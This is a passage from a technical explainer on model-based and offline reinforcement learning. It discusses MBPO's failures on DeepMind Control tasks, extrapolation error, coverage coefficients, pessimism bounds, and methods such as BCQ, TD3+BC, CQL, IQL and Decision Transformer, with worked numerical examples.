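Even so, every penalty in the table exceeds 100, the highest return any policy can earn, so the bound can rank rollout lengths but guarantees nothing about the policy. The model error would have to be under about 0.0019 for the penalty to fall below 100 at this policy shift. The ranking is also very sensitive to model error, since reducing the error by a tenth moves the best length from about 1 to 11. Nobody can measure a neural network's error that precisely, so engineers choose k by trial.

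The better evidence against model exploitation comes from experiments by Janner and colleagues. On Hopper, a trained policy's returns in the model were highly correlated with its returns in the environment. On the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return. They concluded that an ensemble with short rollouts is enough to prevent exploitation. That conclusion seems fair for the tasks they tested, but all of them came from one benchmark.

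### A benchmark where imagined data stopped learning

That benchmark is OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test environments. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) ran MBPO and SAC on six Gym tasks and fifteen from the DeepMind Control Suite. Both collections use the same physics engine and include hoppers, walkers and humanoids. They kept MBPO's settings the same throughout and used single-step rollouts.

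On the Gym tasks, MBPO consistently matched or beat SAC. On six of the DeepMind tasks, it never improved on a random policy, and the same researchers report seven such tasks in a follow-up paper. SAC learned these tasks easily, and MBPO is SAC plus imagined data, so the imagined data must have caused the failure. ALM, another Dyna-style method, failed on the same six tasks and learned them once the researchers removed its imagined data.

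By late 2024, about a thousand papers had cited MBPO, yet Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two that had tested it on the DeepMind tasks. Long computing time may be one reason. They estimate that one of their comparisons would have taken 104 days on a graphics processor with the original program, while their own version finished it in about 4 days.

They then tried the likely explanations:

- **Poor settings.** They tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs on two of the failing tasks. Some reduced the model's error, but none produced a policy that learned reliably.
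- **Too much imagined data.** On humanoid-stand, in which a simulated human body has to stand up, even a small share of imagined data did severe damage.
- **An inaccurate model.** They replaced the learned model with the simulator itself. MBPO then made progress on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks in this test it still did not consistently beat SAC.
- **Networks that had stopped learning.** Restarting the actor and critic from scratch at intervals rescued MBPO on two tasks with a four-legged body. SAC benefited from the same restarts and usually did better.

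The critic's estimates gave a clue. On most of the failing tasks they were either close to zero or far too low.

In the follow-up paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) tested MBPO's model separately from its policy. They trained SAC on humanoid-stand and gradually fed the data from its best run to MBPO's model. This gave the model good data regardless of how MBPO's own policy behaved. Its predicted rewards still clustered near zero, although many of the recorded rewards were much higher.

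The researchers traced this to how MBPO trains its model. Each network predicts the next state and the reward as one list of numbers, and the training loss adds up the errors over the list. Rewards in the DeepMind tasks lie between 0 and 1, while other entries can be on a much larger scale. In a simple squared-error loss, for example, an error of 10 in a joint's speed would add 100, but predicting a reward of 0 when the true reward is 0.8 would add only 0.64. Training therefore does little to correct errors in the reward. Since the model generated 95 percent of the critic's training data, the critic learned that no action would earn a reward.

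The second cause was residual prediction. MBPO's model predicts the change from one state to the next and adds it to the current state, a common choice because most quantities change little in one step. On humanoid-stand, predicting the change gave much higher predicted variance than predicting the next state directly, so the imagined steps were noisy.

The fix rescales the next-state and reward targets separately to mean 0 and variance 1, and makes the model predict the next state directly. Returns stayed low with either change alone. With both, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had failed and maintained its performance on all six Gym tasks. This result also suggests a limit to what can be concluded from the earlier test, in which MBPO fell short of SAC on most tasks even with a perfect model. Differences between the two sets of tasks may explain part of the contrast, but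 the evidence in the papers is not conclusive.

The repaired method still fails on two tasks, hopper-stand and hopper-hop. The hopper has a touch sensor whose reading jumps when the foot meets the ground, and the model's smooth bell-curve predictions fit such jumps poorly. Without the sensor, the method matched SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop, so something else also causes the failure on hopper-hop.

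Objective mismatch best explains the main failure, because the loss weighted each output by its scale, while the policy depended on the reward. Compounding error cannot explain it, since every rollout was one step long. Exploitation of a model that overestimates reward does not fit, since the predicted rewards were too low. Rewards that are predicted too low, like Q-values that are too low, are hard to correct through experience because the policy avoids whatever the model underrates.

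### How the usual remedies fare

MBPO's ensemble of seven networks did not help in this case, because all seven had the same targets and the same loss, so they could all predict a reward near zero. Short rollouts did not help either, since a rollout cannot be shorter than one step.

Another option is to stop a rollout when the model becomes uncertain. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) argued that a model may be accurate in one region and poor in another, so no single rollout length suits all starting states. Their method, MACURA, measures how much the networks' predictions differ at each imagined step, averaged over all pairs of networks, and ends the rollout if the result exceeds a threshold. The threshold adjusts to the disagreement at the first steps of recent rollouts, multiplied by a factor that the engineer sets.

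The theory behind MACURA bounds the error for rollouts that stay inside a trusted region. If the model error there is at most 0.01, with γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the return estimated over five imagined steps is off by at most 0.29. This bound is far more useful than a penalty of 198, although it covers only those five steps. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that MACURA is more data-efficient than earlier methods of this family on standard MuJoCo tasks.

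The bound depends on the real model error, but MACURA can measure only how much its networks disagree, so it relies on networks that agree also being right. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested this on humanoid-stand with MACURA and with M2AC, an older method that keeps the half of the imagined steps with the least disagreement and lowers their rewards in proportion to the disagreement that remains. Both methods stayed at the level of a random policy, but both learned with the repaired model, which shows that filtering the output of a badly trained model is no substitute for training it properly. Lowering the rewards was an especially poor fit because the model already predicted too little reward. The researchers did not tune either method exhaustively, and they used single-step rollouts, so the test does not show how much a cut-off helps when long rollouts are the problem.

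Another approach is to repair the model itself. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking people to compare two imagined transitions and choose the more realistic one. Non-experts can do this, since they can notice when an agent has walked through a wall. They have to be asked about realism because someone judging success might choose the shortcut through the wall. Training then adjusts the model so that the chosen transition becomes more probable than the rejected one. RENEW begins most of its comparisons at states where an ensemble disagrees, because the model is likely to be wrong there.

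On mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 such labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, while the same number of labels from randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2 percent. But comparisons carry little information, so learning a model from scratch took about a million labels to reach roughly the accuracy that 1,000 ordinary recorded transitions gave. The labels came from a program that knew the true rules, not from people, and the main experiments measured prediction error and disagreement instead of the return of a policy trained in the repaired model.

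RENEW would probably not have found the fault on humanoid-stand, because it corrects transitions without training the reward prediction, and it looks for errors where the networks disagree.

A few simple checks can help show whether a learned model is misleading the policy. Comparing predicted rewards with recorded ones, separately from the model's other outputs, reveals a collapsed reward model, which a single total loss can hide. Plotting prediction error against rollout length shows whether errors compound. Running the trained policy in both the model and the environment, as Janner and colleagues did for Hopper, shows whether its score in the model is inflated. Training the same algorithm once without model-generated data shows whether the model helps at all. The last two checks require extra steps in the real environment, but far fewer than would be wasted by training for weeks on a model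 that holds the policy back.

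## Why ordinary value learning fails on a fixed dataset

When trained only on logged data, Q-learning and its deep versions often produce a policy worse than the one that collected the data, even though Q-learning is off-policy and so seems well suited to this setting.

### One update with an untried action

For a recorded step (s, a, r, s′), Q-learning moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). The maximum runs over every action a′ available in s′, including actions that nobody tried there. A table still holds its starting value for such an action, and a neural network estimates its value from similar actions in the data. If the highest of these values exceeds the estimates based on data, it becomes part of the target.

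In the first section's machine example, a log without replacements could not correct the false starting value of 400 for replacing a broken machine. If that log has enough records to learn everything else, repeated updates settle on these values:

| State | Action | True value | Value learned from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Maintain | 328 | 400 |
| Running | Skip maintenance | 312.6 | 390 |
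| Broken | Repair | 308 | 380 |
| Broken | Replace | 245.2 | 400 |

The one false entry raises the other three by more than 70 dollars each, although the log has plenty of data on those actions. The resulting policy is to replace the machine at every breakdown. Its true value to an owner with a running machine is 162 dollars, less than half of what maintaining and repairing would earn.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, prove a general version of this for tabular Q-learning. On a fixed dataset, Q-learning converges to the optimal values of a different decision problem, in which every untried action ends the episode with a reward equal to that action's initial value estimate. In the example, buying a new machine would end the episode with a reward of $400.

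Overestimation can occur even when no single estimate is badly wrong. Suppose ten untried actions are equally good, and the critic's estimates of them have independent errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates is then too high by about 0.15 on average. If this recurs at every backup with γ = 0.99, the bias B converges to the solution of B = 0.99 × (B + 0.154), which is about 15. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100.

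The calculation is pessimistic in two ways: it ignores errors shared by all actions, which would not change which action has the highest estimate, and it ignores the case where one action is clearly better, which would usually have the highest estimate anyway. But a robot has far more than ten possible actions, and with 100 the excess at each backup rises to 0.25. The policy suffers because errors are larger where data are thin, so the maximum tends to favor the actions with the least data in the log. A bias that raised every estimate equally would do no harm.

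Fujimoto and colleagues call the critic's error on such actions extrapolation error. They attribute it to missing data and two related causes. First, a log with only a few records of a random outcome gives the wrong probabilities. For example, if both recorded repairs happened to succeed, repairs seem never to fail. Second, training weights each action by how often it appears in the log, so the critic may be inaccurate on rare actions that the new policy takes often.

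Fujimoto and colleagues note that the error can be useful when the agent can act, since it leads the agent to explore what it knows least about, but with a fixed dataset the agent can't explore. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) expresses the error at one step as a local error plus γ times the error at the next step, so each update passes the overestimate back to earlier states.

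### Learning from another agent's buffer

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, with DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. One DDPG agent collected the data by acting. A second agent, using the same algorithm, learned only from that data. The researchers prepared three kinds of buffer:

| Buffer | How the first agent filled it | Explanation it tests |
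|---|---|---|
| Final | It trained for 1 million steps with large random noise on its actions, and the second agent then received everything | The data lack variety |
| Concurrent | It trained for 1 million steps with less noise, while the second agent learned from the same growing buffer | The data or the algorithm are not good enough to learn from |
| Imitation | It had already finished training and acted as an expert for 1 million steps | The data show poor behavior |

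The second agent did significantly worse than the first with all three buffers, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged.

The concurrent buffer gives the most telling result, because both agents learned from identical data with the same algorithm. The first agent learned well and had stable value estimates, yet the second fell far behind in every trial. Only the first agent's actions filled the buffer, so when it overrated an action, it tried the action and recorded the result. If the second agent overrated a different action, the buffer might contain nothing to correct the error.

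The second agent failed to learn the task even from the expert's data. It soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, because the critic overestimated their value. An expert's log contains few bad actions, so it offers little evidence that they are bad.

The failure also occurs in tasks with only a few possible actions, unlike Hopper, where continuous actions make gaps in the data unavoidable. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on several Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of joystick moves, using logs that each came from a single behavior policy. The algorithms did worse than that policy, and worse than DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, when DQN could play the games itself. The algorithms that performed best also had stable value estimates, which is consistent with extrapolation error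 being the cause.

### Shift in actions and shift in states

Distribution shift causes problems during both training and deployment. In training, every state in an update comes from the log, but the next action a′ may not, so the critic may have to estimate the value of an action that was never logged in that state. At deployment, the policy's actions determine which states come next, so it can also reach states that the log barely covers.

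The distribution of states can shift even if the policy chooses only familiar actions. Suppose machines become less reliable the more often they have been repaired, and the previous owner tossed a coin at every breakdown to decide between repair and replacement. The log contains many examples of both actions, but only one machine in 1,024 was repaired at each of its first ten breakdowns. An owner who always repairs will bring every machine to that point, where the estimates rest on very few records.

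Keeping the policy to actions that appear in the log therefore removes untried actions from the update, but does not guarantee enough data about where the recorded actions lead. Fujimoto and colleagues show that if each action always has the same result in a given state, one record of each step is enough to evaluate a policy without extrapolation error, provided the policy takes only recorded actions in recorded states. If results are random, the recorded frequencies must match the true probabilities wherever the policy goes, which may take unlimited data.

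### Measuring coverage

Coverage describes how well the log includes what a target policy would do. The standard measure compares how often the policy and the log visit each state-action pair:

C = max over (s, a) of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the share of the target policy's steps spent on the pair (s, a), and μ(s, a) is the pair's share of the log. If the policy visits a pair that is not in the log, C is infinite.

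Suppose the log covers 1,000 weeks with the machine of the first section, whose failure chances do not change with age. The table compares it with two policies' long-run behavior:

| State and action | Share of the log | Maintain and repair: share | Ratio | Maintain and replace: share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, maintain | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 2.4 |
| Running, skip maintenance | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
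| Broken, repair | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken, replace | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 29 |

The coefficient is 2 for maintaining and repairing, which is the best policy, and 29 for maintaining and replacing. If the log contained no replacements, the first coefficient would still be about 2, but the second would be infinite.

Coverage of all policies, usually called concentrability, requires one finite limit on the ratio for every possible policy, including foolish ones. Coverage of one good policy requires a finite limit only for the policy the learner hopes to match. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, write C* for the coefficient of the optimal policy. C* = 1 means the log came from the optimal policy, and larger values mean the log contains more other behavior.

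To cover all policies, a dataset must include enough trials of every bad action to measure its effects. Operators rarely run that many, but those trials aren't needed to cover one good policy.

The visit ratio can be too strict when the critic generalizes. A log of room temperatures may include 20.4 and 20.6 degrees but not 20.5, and the ratio treats this as a complete gap. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a coefficient from earlier work that compares errors instead of visits. The coefficient is the largest possible ratio of the average squared Bellman error on the policy's steps to that on the log's steps, where the Bellman error is the difference between a critic's estimate and its updated value. This coefficient never exceeds the visit ratio.

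### When good coverage is not enough

Coverage concerns the data. Guarantees for value learning also need an assumption about which functions the critic can represent. Two such assumptions are common:

- Realizability means that the critic can represent the true optimal Q-function.
- Bellman completeness means that a Bellman update of any function the critic can represent gives another function it can represent.

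Completeness is much harder to satisfy, and making the critic more flexible can break it. A critic that can represent only the optimal Q-function is complete, because a Bellman update leaves that function unchanged. Adding one wrong function breaks completeness if its Bellman update is neither itself nor the optimal Q-function. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) names completeness and coverage of all policies as the two main difficulties of the field.

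In ordinary supervised learning, realizability (the model can represent the true function) and varied data are enough to learn from a reasonable number of samples. They are not enough for sequences of decisions. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) show in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that estimating a policy's value can require on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. This is true even if a weighted sum of known features gives the exact Q-function of every policy and the dataset varies equally in every direction of the feature space.

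Their example has several ordinary states and one special state at each step, and the log contains only the ordinary ones. With 8 features there are 4 ordinary states, and the special state's features are half the sum of theirs. If each ordinary state is worth q, the special state must be worth ½ × 4q = 2q. One action in every ordinary state leads to the next step's special state. An ordinary state is therefore worth twice as much as an ordinary state one step later, and any error shared by the later states' values also doubles.

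After 20 steps, the doubling amounts to a factor of about a million, so a policy can be worth 0 or 1 depending on whether the average reward at the last step is zero or one millionth. The recorded rewards there are +1 or −1 with nearly equal probability, so telling those two averages apart takes on the order of a trillion samples.

The log in this example covers the features but contains no visits to the special states, so the visit ratio is infinite for any policy that reaches them. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as too little coverage and suggest that covering the features may be the wrong assumption. They then prove that realizability can be insufficient even when the log covers every policy.

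In their construction, only the first decision matters. Action 1 has a known value. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states, each of which leads either to a reward of 1 or to nothing. The log also includes many intermediate states that no policy can reach, and these lead either to a state Z or to nothing. The learner has to decide which of two worlds produced the log:

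| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that action 2 can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to the reward | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of logged intermediate steps that end in the reward | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Share that end in nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Action 1 is worth as much as a 3/8 chance of the reward, so action 2 is better only in World B. The totals in the log are identical in both worlds. The rewards in Z would distinguish the two worlds, but the log omits them, and coverage can hold without them because no policy reaches Z. The coverage coefficient is at most 16 for all policies, and the critic has only two candidate functions, one of which is exactly right. To learn which one is right, the learner needs to see the same intermediate state more than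 once, which rarely happens when there are many such states.

Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage, because the irrelevant states hide the relevant ones. An agent that could act would try action 2 a few dozen times and count the rewards. For any offline method, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. Leaving out a constant, that is about 100 samples for a million states, which is no obstacle in practice, but ten billion for 10³⁰ possible camera images.

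A second theorem covers logs collected by real policies, which contain no unreachable states, by using states that are reachable but rare. The required number of samples grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient C or the effective horizon. The exponential term is 2^(C/32), which is only 4 at C = 64, the smallest value the theorem allows, so the bound is weak unless coverage is much poorer. Both constructions also need random transitions. If each action in a given state always has the same result, realizability and coverage of all policies are enough.

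These worst cases show that no algorithm can rely on realizability and coverage alone, but they do not rule out learning from a typical log. Wang and colleagues give two conditions that would make the problem tractable in their setting: completeness for the policy under evaluation, and a small shift between the log and the policy at each step. Their bound on the squared error contains the product of the shifts over all steps. Over 20 steps, a shift of 1.1 per step multiplies the bound by about 6.7, and a shift of 2 per step multiplies it by about a million.

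### What pessimism can guarantee

Pessimism means lowering value estimates that the data support poorly. Suppose action A has an average reward of 0.50 over 400 records, and action B has 0.60 over 4 records. A penalty of 1/√n, where n is the number of records, is 0.05 for A and 0.50 for B. The lowered estimates are 0.45 and 0.10, so the learner chooses A.

A short argument shows why this helps. Let Q̂ be the estimate and b a penalty at least as large as its error. If a* is the best action and â has the highest lowered estimate, then

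Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − b(â) ≥ Q̂(a*) − b(a*) ≥ Q(a*) − 2b(a*)

The learner therefore loses at most 2b(a*), which depends only on how well the log covers the best action, a*. Without the penalty, the bound would be b(a*) + b(â), where the chosen action, â, is often one with few records and an average that is high by chance. If B really is the better action, a pessimistic learner misses it, which is consistent with the bound because a* is then B and b(B) is large.

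Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this argument to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts the penalty at each step. They identify two sources of loss. Pessimism removes spurious correlation, which arises when a rarely recorded action happened to earn a high reward. The other source is intrinsic uncertainty, which no method can remove because the log contains too little information about the best policy.

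The only assumption about the log is that, given the recorded state and action, its rewards and next states follow the same rules as the environment the policy will face. The earlier decision-makers may have chosen their actions in any way, even to mislead. But the assumption can fail if a doctor chose treatments based on symptoms missing from the record, because the results would then depend on more than the recorded state and action.

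This does not contradict the lower bounds. Jin and colleagues prove near-optimality for linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. Every Bellman update is therefore linear in those features, which gives the completeness that the hard examples lack. Their result for general problems requires a penalty that reliably exceeds the error, but does not provide one for a neural network.

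Rashidinejad and colleagues calculated how much data pessimism needs in a table with S states and N samples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds on the loss are

- S / ((1 − γ)⁴ · N) if C* is within 1/N of 1
- √( S · C* / ((1 − γ)⁵ · N) ) otherwise

Doubling the expert data halves the first bound, but the second needs four times as much data to halve. With two states, γ = 0.9 and C* = 2, it takes 400,000 samples to bring the second bound down to 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible return. These formulas are better for comparing kinds of logged data than for deciding how many records to collect.

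Pessimism is also not always the best choice. Suppose a problem has a single decision and each of 100 records has an 80 percent chance of showing the best action, so C* = 1.25. Copying the log by choosing its most common action fails with a probability of at most about 2 in ten billion, while the bound for pessimism allows a loss of about 0.11. Copying is better here, but only someone who knows that the log comes from a good decision-maker can rely on it. When there are two or more states and the best action depends on the state, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that pessimism achieves the best possible rate for single decisions without knowing C*. For sequences of decisions, they prove this only for part of the range of C* and conjecture the rest.

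Pessimism is therefore most useful when nobody knows how good the log is. Microsoft Research says one of its own pessimistic algorithms fails gracefully as the data get worse, whereas earlier methods could fail catastrophically. But the uncertainty is hard to measure. In tabular problems, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times that state and action appear in the log. With camera images, almost every state occurs only once, so counts no longer distinguish well-supported actions from guesses.

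## Methods for learning from a fixed dataset

The simplest way to learn from a log is behavioral cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a network to predict the logged action from the logged state, ignoring the rewards. It has no critic, so it cannot overestimate the value of an untried action. But it copies the log's bad actions along with its good ones, so it usually does no better than the behavior policy.

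Most offline reinforcement learning methods keep the critic to perform better, and differ in how they stop it from overrating untried actions.

### Staying near the behavior policy

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ) in the 2018 paper in which they identified extrapolation error. BCQ trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the dataset. For each state, it samples several candidate actions from this model, adjusts each one slightly with a second network, and selects the one with the highest value according to the critic. The learning target uses the same restricted choice instead of the maximum over all actions.

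When there are only a few possible actions, it is enough to exclude from the maximum those that the behavior policy rarely takes. In the machine example, the log contains no replacements, so the maximum for a broken machine covers only repairs. The false value of 400 then never enters a target, and the other three values are learned correctly.

The number of candidates sets how far BCQ can depart from the log. With one candidate, BCQ is close to cloning, but with thousands, the generative model will sometimes produce an odd action whose value the critic may overestimate. A small number of candidates can miss the best action. If that action makes up 1 percent of the logged actions in some state, ten candidates include it only about 10 percent of the time.

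TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu introduced in 2021, needs no generative model. It takes TD3, an ordinary actor-critic method, and adds a cloning term to the policy's objective. The policy π maximizes

Q(s, π(s)) − α · (π(s) − a)²

where a is the logged action and α sets the strength of the pull towards it. Suppose a robot arm's log contains only torques near 0.2 in some state. The true value of a torque is twice its size up to 0.5, where the arm hits its stop. The critic has learned the slope correctly but extends it in a straight line. The objective then chooses a torque of 0.2 + 1/α:

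| α | Chosen torque | Critic's estimate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.42 | Hardly better than copying, which is worth 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.90 | More than twice the value of copying |
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.40 | The arm hits its stop |

The best α depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times larger, α = 4 would give a torque of 2.7. TD3+BC therefore divides the Q-values by their average size.

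The main weakness is that the cloning term draws the policy equally towards good and bad logged actions. The squared distance can also lead to a bad compromise between actions. If half the drivers in a log pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the action closest to both is to drive straight into it. Some newer methods use a flow policy, a network that turns random noise into an action in several small steps and can represent both choices.

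### Lowering the values of unsupported actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar, Aurick Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes how the critic learns instead of restricting the policy. Besides the usual squared Bellman error, the critic minimizes

α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The sum runs over all actions a′, and a is the logged action. The first part is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when some other action has a higher value than the logged one. Training lowers high values in general and raises the values of logged actions.

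In a table, with half the squared error as the ordinary loss, this has a simple result. Let β be an action's share of the log in a given state, and let p be its share if each action had a probability proportional to exp Q. The critic settles at the ordinary target minus

α · (p/β − 1)

For an action with β = 0.01 and p = 0.5, the estimated value falls by 49α. For the usual action, with β = 0.99 and p = 0.5, it rises by about 0.5α. If an action is missing from the log, training keeps lowering its estimated value because no recorded result counteracts the decrease.

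Conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalizes an action based on its share of the log, not the number of times it appears. An action with a one percent share has 10 trials in a log of 1,000 records but 10,000 in a log of a million, which is enough to estimate its value well. CQL penalizes the action equally in both logs unless the engineer lowers the penalty weight α for the larger one. It can therefore reject a rare action that the data show to be the best.

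### Learning only from actions in the data

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), published by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine in 2021, never evaluates the critic on actions outside the dataset. It trains the critic Q(s, a) toward the target r + γ · V(s′), and trains V(s) on the Q-values of the actions logged in state s.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains V(s) to estimate an expectile of the Q-values of the dataset's actions in state s. An expectile is an average that, here, gives more weight to high values. With x = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss is τ · x² when x is positive and (1 − τ) · x² when it is negative, where τ is between 0.5 and 1. A plain average would estimate the value of the behavior policy, as the older method SARSA does.

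Suppose five logged actions in one state have Q-values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. For τ = 0.9, the loss is smallest at the V where the weighted gaps above and below balance:

0.9 × (10 − V) = 0.1 × [ (V − 1) + (V − 2) + (V − 3) + (V − 4) ]

This gives V = 7.69. Other settings give:

| τ | V |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 (the average) |
| 0.7 | 5.26 |
| 0.9 | 7.69 |
| 0.99 | 9.71 |

As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest value among the logged actions, which is the maximum that Q-learning needs, without any untried actions.

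Having two functions also separates the effect of chance from the effect of the chosen action. Q uses an ordinary squared error, so it averages over the possible results of an action, and only V's loss gives more weight to high values. If V learned directly from r + γ · V(s′) with an expectile loss, a lucky result would raise its estimate even if the action was no better than the others.

IQL has trouble when good actions are rare. If 99 logged actions are worth 1 and one is worth 10, τ = 0.9 gives V = 1.75, close to the value of ordinary behavior. Raising τ to 0.99 gives V = 5.5, but that estimate depends heavily on one record, which may be wrong.

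IQL also learns values, not a policy. Its original version extracts the policy by advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a form of behavior cloning that weights each logged action by exp(α · [Q(s, a) − V(s)]). A larger α gives the critic more influence over the policy, the opposite of its effect in TD3+BC.

### Predicting actions from a desired return

Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021) learns to choose actions without a critic. It trains a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, to predict each logged action from recent states, previous actions and returns-to-go. A return-to-go is the sum of the rewards still to come in the trajectory. At deployment, the engineer enters a high desired return, and the network outputs the action that usually came before such a return.

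This is reasonable when an action always has the same result, because a high return is then evidence of good decisions. In a random environment, a high return may be evidence of luck. Take a single week with a running machine:

| Action | Possible profits | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain | $80 (probability 0.6) or −$20 (0.4) | $40 |
| Skip maintenance | $100 (probability 0.3) or $0 (0.7) | $30 |

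In every logged week with a profit of $100, the owner skipped maintenance and was lucky. A Decision Transformer conditioned on a return of $100 will therefore skip maintenance every time and earn an average of $30. More records would not change this. Conditioning on $80 would produce the better action, but the owner would need to know the average profit of each action to choose that target. A critic estimates those averages.

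### Too much and too little conservatism

Each method has a setting that decides how closely the policy follows the log:

| Method | Setting | Too cautious | Too bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Number of candidates | One sample, so close to cloning | Odd samples with inflated values |
| TD3+BC | Cloning strength α | Large α copies good and bad actions | Small α allows untried actions |
| CQL | Penalty strength α | Large α rejects rare good actions | Small α leaves overestimates in place |
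| IQL | Expectile τ | τ near 0.5 gives the value of average behavior | τ near 1 relies on a few high estimates |

Decision Transformer's desired return is less predictable, since a higher target may ask for better decisions or better luck.

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) measured how the cloning strength α affects a simulated four-legged robot that has to reach goals in a maze. It used DDPG+BC, an objective very close to TD3+BC's. With a large α, more data for training the policy helped, but more data for training the critic made little difference, because the critic hardly affected the policy. With a small α, the critic's data mattered most. An intermediate value of 1.0 did well throughout, even with a log of only 100,000 steps.

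An engineer with only logged data cannot find the best setting by running each policy in the environment. The critic's estimate is also a poor guide. In the arm example, it is highest for the torque that drives the arm into its stop.

### When offline learning beats copying

Cloning avoids most of this tuning, so it is worth knowing when the extra trouble pays. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared guarantees for cloning and for a pessimistic method in a table. They assumed that the total reward of any trajectory is at most 1, as in tasks with a single reward for success. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

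- (C* − 1) · H/2 + S · H/N for cloning
- √(C* · S · H/N) + C* · S · H/N for the pessimistic method

where H is the effective horizon, S the number of states, N the number of logged steps and C* the coverage coefficient of the best policy. Take 10 states, a horizon of 100 and a million steps. With perfect expert data, C* = 1 and the bounds are 0.001 for cloning and 0.033 for pessimism. With C* = 1.01, the bound for cloning rises to 0.50, while the other stays at 0.033. These are upper limits and not predictions, but they show how quickly cloning's guarantee weakens when the log departs from the best policy.

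When C* is exactly 1, no method can improve on cloning's guarantee without further assumptions. The loss then comes from states missing from the log, where neither method has data. But C* can exceed 1 even if the expert never makes a mistake, for example when the robot starts from different positions after deployment than it did in the log.

Offline RL can also outperform behavioral cloning on near-expert data if only a few states are critical, meaning that only a few actions there lead to a good result. For example, a robot reaching for a cup can approach it in many ways but has to close its fingers correctly. Offline RL can use rewards to learn that many actions are good enough in the non-critical states, while cloning uses its data to reproduce the expert's particular choice. This advantage disappears on a cliff path, where any wrong step is fatal and so every state is critical.

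Noisy data favor offline learning most clearly on long tasks. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the log includes enough visits to the states the best policy reaches, offline learning's loss grows with √H, where H is the task length, while the loss from cloning the same amount of expert data grows with H. An expert's log may contain no examples of recovering from a mistake, but a noisy version contains mistakes and their consequences, from which a critic can learn to avoid or correct them.

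In their experiments, a simulated robot arm learned three tasks from camera images. The first three columns of results use expert data, and the last uses the same amount of data from a noisy expert, including failed attempts. The numbers are success rates in percent:

| Task | Cloning | Untuned CQL | Tuned CQL | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
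| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Tuning made a large difference. The researchers tuned by inspecting the learned Q-values, without running the policy. Where these values became extremely negative, the researchers added dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. The comparison unfairly favored cloning, because cloning's results came from the best version found during training.

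CQL did not beat cloning on every task. On expert demonstrations of opening a door with a simulated hand, cloning succeeded 86.3 percent of the time and tuned CQL 79.1 percent. In a medium-sized maze, the two were about equal on expert data (53.2 and 55.9 percent), but with more varied starting positions CQL led 67.0 to 55.2. On seven Atari games, CQL trained on noisy data clearly beat cloning trained on expert data. The robot-arm results depend on scripted noise that happened to cover the useful states, so they do not show that any poor dataset beats a good one.

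### Joining parts of different trajectories

A simple improvement on cloning is to copy only the trajectories with the highest returns. This filtered cloning uses the rewards, but it discards the useful parts of failed attempts.

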